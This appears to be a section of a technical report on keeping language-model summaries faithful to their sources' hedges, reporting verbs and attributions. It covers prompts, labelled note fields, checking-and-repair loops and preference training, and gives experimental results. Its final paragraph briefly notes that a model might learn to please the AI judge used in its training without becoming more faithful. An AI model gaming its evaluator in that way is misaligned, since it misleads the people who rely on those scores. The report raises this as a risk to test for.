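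One instruction may fix some features of a text but not others. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal stories, asking models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the loss of clauses that describe events by 97 per cent, but the loss of causal connecting words by only 17 per cent. Neither feature is a reporting verb, but an evaluator should expect similar unevenness among reporting verbs, hedges and attributions, and measure each separately. Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt made several older models' summaries worse, which is another reason to test a prompt before relying on it.

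### Keeping the source's verb

The next step is to tell the model to reuse the reporting verb that the source attached to each speaker, or to quote the verb and hedge directly where the wording is sensitive. This adds a few words per claim. The evidence that it helps is only indirect. In the news task, gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the source's verbs and had the lowest distortion of the five models that Belem and colleagues first compared. But they didn't instruct any model to do this, and gpt-5.4-nano's distortion may be lower for other reasons.

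A program can check whether a summary follows this instruction more easily than whether it is faithful in general, because it only has to compare each speaker's reporting verb in the summary with the one in the source. It must still match the claims correctly. The remedy has failed if the summary attaches the verb to another speaker, or keeps the verb but drops the hedge, as when "said the wall may have failed" becomes "said the wall failed".

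Quoting a whole phrase, as in a ministry's statement that the wall "may have failed", keeps the hedge and shows whose it is, but quoting only "may" looks like sarcasm. When a summary combines several articles, using a neutral verb for every speaker is safer than copying each journalist's verb.

### Labelled fields

A system that stores notes can keep a claim's standing in a separate field instead of in the sentence. Kwon tested this in *Explicit, Not Longer* with 60 invented claims in seven categories, including office projects, medicine and news. Each claim appeared in two forms. In the first, the claim stood on its own line, followed by labelled lines for its source and certainty. For example, one note recorded a penicillin allergy, with the patient's son as the source and a certainty line warning that nobody had checked the medical records.

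The other form put the same information in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed the test note and seven irrelevant notes into a summary of at most 25 or 12 words. Everything except the form of the test note stayed the same. A model that saw only the summary judged whether it presented the claim as fact, included the doubt or source, or left the claim out. With two word limits and three runs each, there were 360 trials of each form per model.

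| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stance kept, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Stance kept, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Difference before rounding, in points | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 10.8 to 20.6 | 8.9 to 21.9 |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |
| Ties | 21 | 22 |

The counts of claims are the most convincing part, because a few extreme cases can't produce them. Kwon then wrote 60 more claims and, before running them on Haiku, published a prediction and a rule for judging it. Fields kept the stance in 28.6 per cent of trials and brackets kept it in 13.1 per cent. Fields did better on 38 claims and brackets on one.

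A note can lose its stance because the model states the claim as fact or drops it. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stated labelled claims as fact in 11 per cent of trials and bracketed claims in 28 per cent, but dropped them at similar rates (45 and 52 per cent). Over both limits, about half of Haiku's gain from labelling came from dropping fewer claims. Sonnet dropped labelled and bracketed claims equally often, so its gain came from keeping the doubt.

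These conditions are harsh, since even the looser of the two limits allows only about three words per note. At more generous limits the effect was small, and Kwon makes no claim for it there. Even with fields, Haiku lost the stance more than two-thirds of the time. The results also come from two models by one company and from notes written for a machine, so they are weak evidence of how labels would affect a summary for human readers.

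### Why ten claims misled Kwon

Kwon had first run the experiment on ten claims, all about office work. At the same two word limits, fields had an advantage of only 3.7 points on each model, and the intervals included zero. An earlier draft concluded that the effect disappeared when the analysis counted each claim, rather than each trial, as one observation. It also concluded that the effect existed on Haiku and Opus but not on the Sonnet models.

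Both conclusions were wrong. With 60 claims in the test, Sonnet 4.5's advantage rose from 3.7 to 15.3 points, although the model was the same. Treating each claim as one observation had been correct, but ten claims from one setting were so few that three unusual wordings could move the average either way. Kwon considers the supposed difference between models the more dangerous mistake because it was interesting enough to publish. A second judge had agreed with it, but this didn't expose the mistake because the problem was in the claims, not the scoring.

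The same could easily happen in a test of reporting verbs. If the test used only ten articles about one election, one model might appear to favour the government and another might not, when the difference comes from a few quotations.

### What the labels contribute

Labelled notes differ from bracketed ones in several ways at once, so Kwon tried four more forms of each note. Each row in this table compares two forms and shows the change in the share of trials that kept the stance.

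| Difference between the two forms | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels added | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Brackets removed | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Source and certainty in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Separate lines instead of brackets | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Irrelevant sentence added to a bracketed note | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Only the labels gave a statistically significant gain on both models. Full sentences made the largest difference on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet, so testing either model alone would have supported a confident explanation that the other model's results contradict. Extra length helped neither model, and its apparent harm on Sonnet is doubtful because a word-based checker that uses no model found a change in the opposite direction. That checker can't recognise the labels, so the evidence for them comes from model judges and a small sample that Kwon annotated by hand.

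A note that gives the source and certainty in full sentences may work as well as one with fields. Kwon found no clear difference between them, though the test was too small to show that they are equal. Fields have the practical advantage that a program can check them. It can check that the certainty field doesn't read "asserted" when the source text hedges, that the source field is filled in when the text names a speaker, and that the date field is filled in when the text dates the claim.

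The method requires only one change to the prompt and slightly longer notes, and all the experiments together cost less than 14 dollars. In a pilot with ten notes, a model filled in all four fields every time, and the number of notes that kept their stance after compression rose from three to seven. A pilot this small shows only that the method can work.

The most serious failure is a field with the wrong value, such as "asserted" for a rumour. A check for empty fields won't catch it, and the label may make the error look more official than a careless sentence would.

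Fields also did badly when sources disagreed. Three of the six claims on which they performed worst had conflicting sources. In one, the sales team said that the Helsinki office managed a client, while the account plan listed Berlin. The note had only one place for a source, so it had to hold both there, and the compressor treated the result like any other clause it could cut. Across the seven claims with conflicting sources, fields had an advantage of 12 points on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet.

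### The flood wall as two records

The flood-wall story would have this problem because it involves a dispute. A single record might read "inspections were skipped; source: ministry says yes, contractor says no; certainty: contested". That loses the ministry's "may", because "contested" describes the dispute, not how sure the ministry was.

Kwon suggests leaving room for more than one source but hasn't tested it. A simple version gives each speaker a separate record and adds a field for the verb:

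| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The flood wall failed because inspections were skipped | Inspections were carried out |
| Source | The ministry | The contractor |
| Verb | said | said |
| Certainty | "may" | No hedge |
| Disputed by | The contractor | The ministry |

A model that writes from these records, with an instruction to use every field, could produce this:

> The ministry said the wall may have failed because inspections were skipped; the contractor said they were not.

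This has 18 words, so the distortion in the "revealed" summary saved only one word. A program can check that both records have a source and that the ministry's certainty field contains the hedge. It can also compare the verbs with those in the source text, which would catch "revealed" and "claimed".

The model could still fill in the records correctly and then write "claimed" in the summary, so the check has to cover the summary as well as the records.

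### Checking and rewriting

A system can also look for the shift after the text is written and send the faulty sentences back. FACTWASH does this with stored notes. For summaries, the checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* could serve as a starting point. Its questions cover lost hedges, added words such as "exactly", and changes from "likely" to "possible" or "certain". It would need another question about reporting verbs.

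Kwon tested a repair step in ten sessions, and none of the ten final verdicts changed. A checker flagged eight notes and asked the model to restore what it had dropped, which used 23.4 per cent more input text. The model restored the missing doubt, usually in brackets, as in "(per informal report)", but the next compression removed the bracketed text.

Four of the repaired notes happened to use labelled lines, and three of them kept their stance through the compression, compared with none of the four that used brackets. Eight notes are too few to prove much, but Kwon got the idea for the larger experiment from them.

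The practical lesson is to check the last version, which a person or another system will use. Finding out which step causes the loss is also worthwhile, but can be difficult. Kwon's checker suggested that the doubt disappeared when the model first took notes, while a reading of the same notes suggested that it disappeared later.

A system could also generate several summaries and keep the one whose certainty is closest to the source's. Belem and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. If each of four summaries had an independent 40 per cent chance of a shift, the chance of a shift in all four would be under 3 per cent. But the attempts aren't independent, because a model that shifts a claim once will probably shift it again. With four drafts and a judge that checks each one twice, once in each order, the system would also make 12 model calls instead of one.

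Repair can damage summaries when shifts are rare, because most flags are then false alarms that send faithful sentences back for rewriting. If the repaired summaries contain more hedges than their sources, or if "allegedly" starts to appear beside undisputed facts, repair is adding new stance shifts. An evaluator should also count how many flagged sentences are still faulty after repair, because the number of repairs doesn't show whether they worked.

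### Training on faithful examples

Training is the most expensive remedy and makes sense only for someone who controls the model and has a large, steady volume of similar summaries. The simplest version trains the model on source texts paired with summaries that preserve their stance. Preference training can instead use a better and a worse summary of the same text, adjusting the model to make the better one more probable. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) does this for factual accuracy, using a method called DPO.

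The two summaries in each pair should differ only in the words that convey stance. For example, the better flood-wall summary would use "said" and "may", while the worse one would use "revealed" and "caused" in the same sentence. If the better summary were also longer or clearer, the model might learn to prefer those qualities. Some pairs also need a worse summary that adds doubt, or the model may learn that more hedging is always better.

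Belem and colleagues list both kinds of training as ideas for future work, so the evidence comes from related problems. Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed the KL penalty on emotional words, which raised the variance of sentiment from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. It had been 0.210 before preference training. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction that significantly reduced bias against uncertainty in every reward model tested. The correction also made the models favour uncertainty more in general, so it could add needless hedges as well as preserve necessary ones.

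Zhou and colleagues recommend acting earlier, by adding more hedged examples to the training data and teaching raters about the bias. They also consider swapping the labels on some existing ratings but warn that this could introduce biases nobody has noticed yet.

A model may learn to score well with the AI judge that selected its training examples without becoming more faithful. The sign is that its scores improve with that judge but not with human readers or another company's judge. The model may also preserve stance only in the kind of text it was trained on, so a test for a model trained on science news should include disputes between politicians, court reports and plain factual notices that need no hedge.
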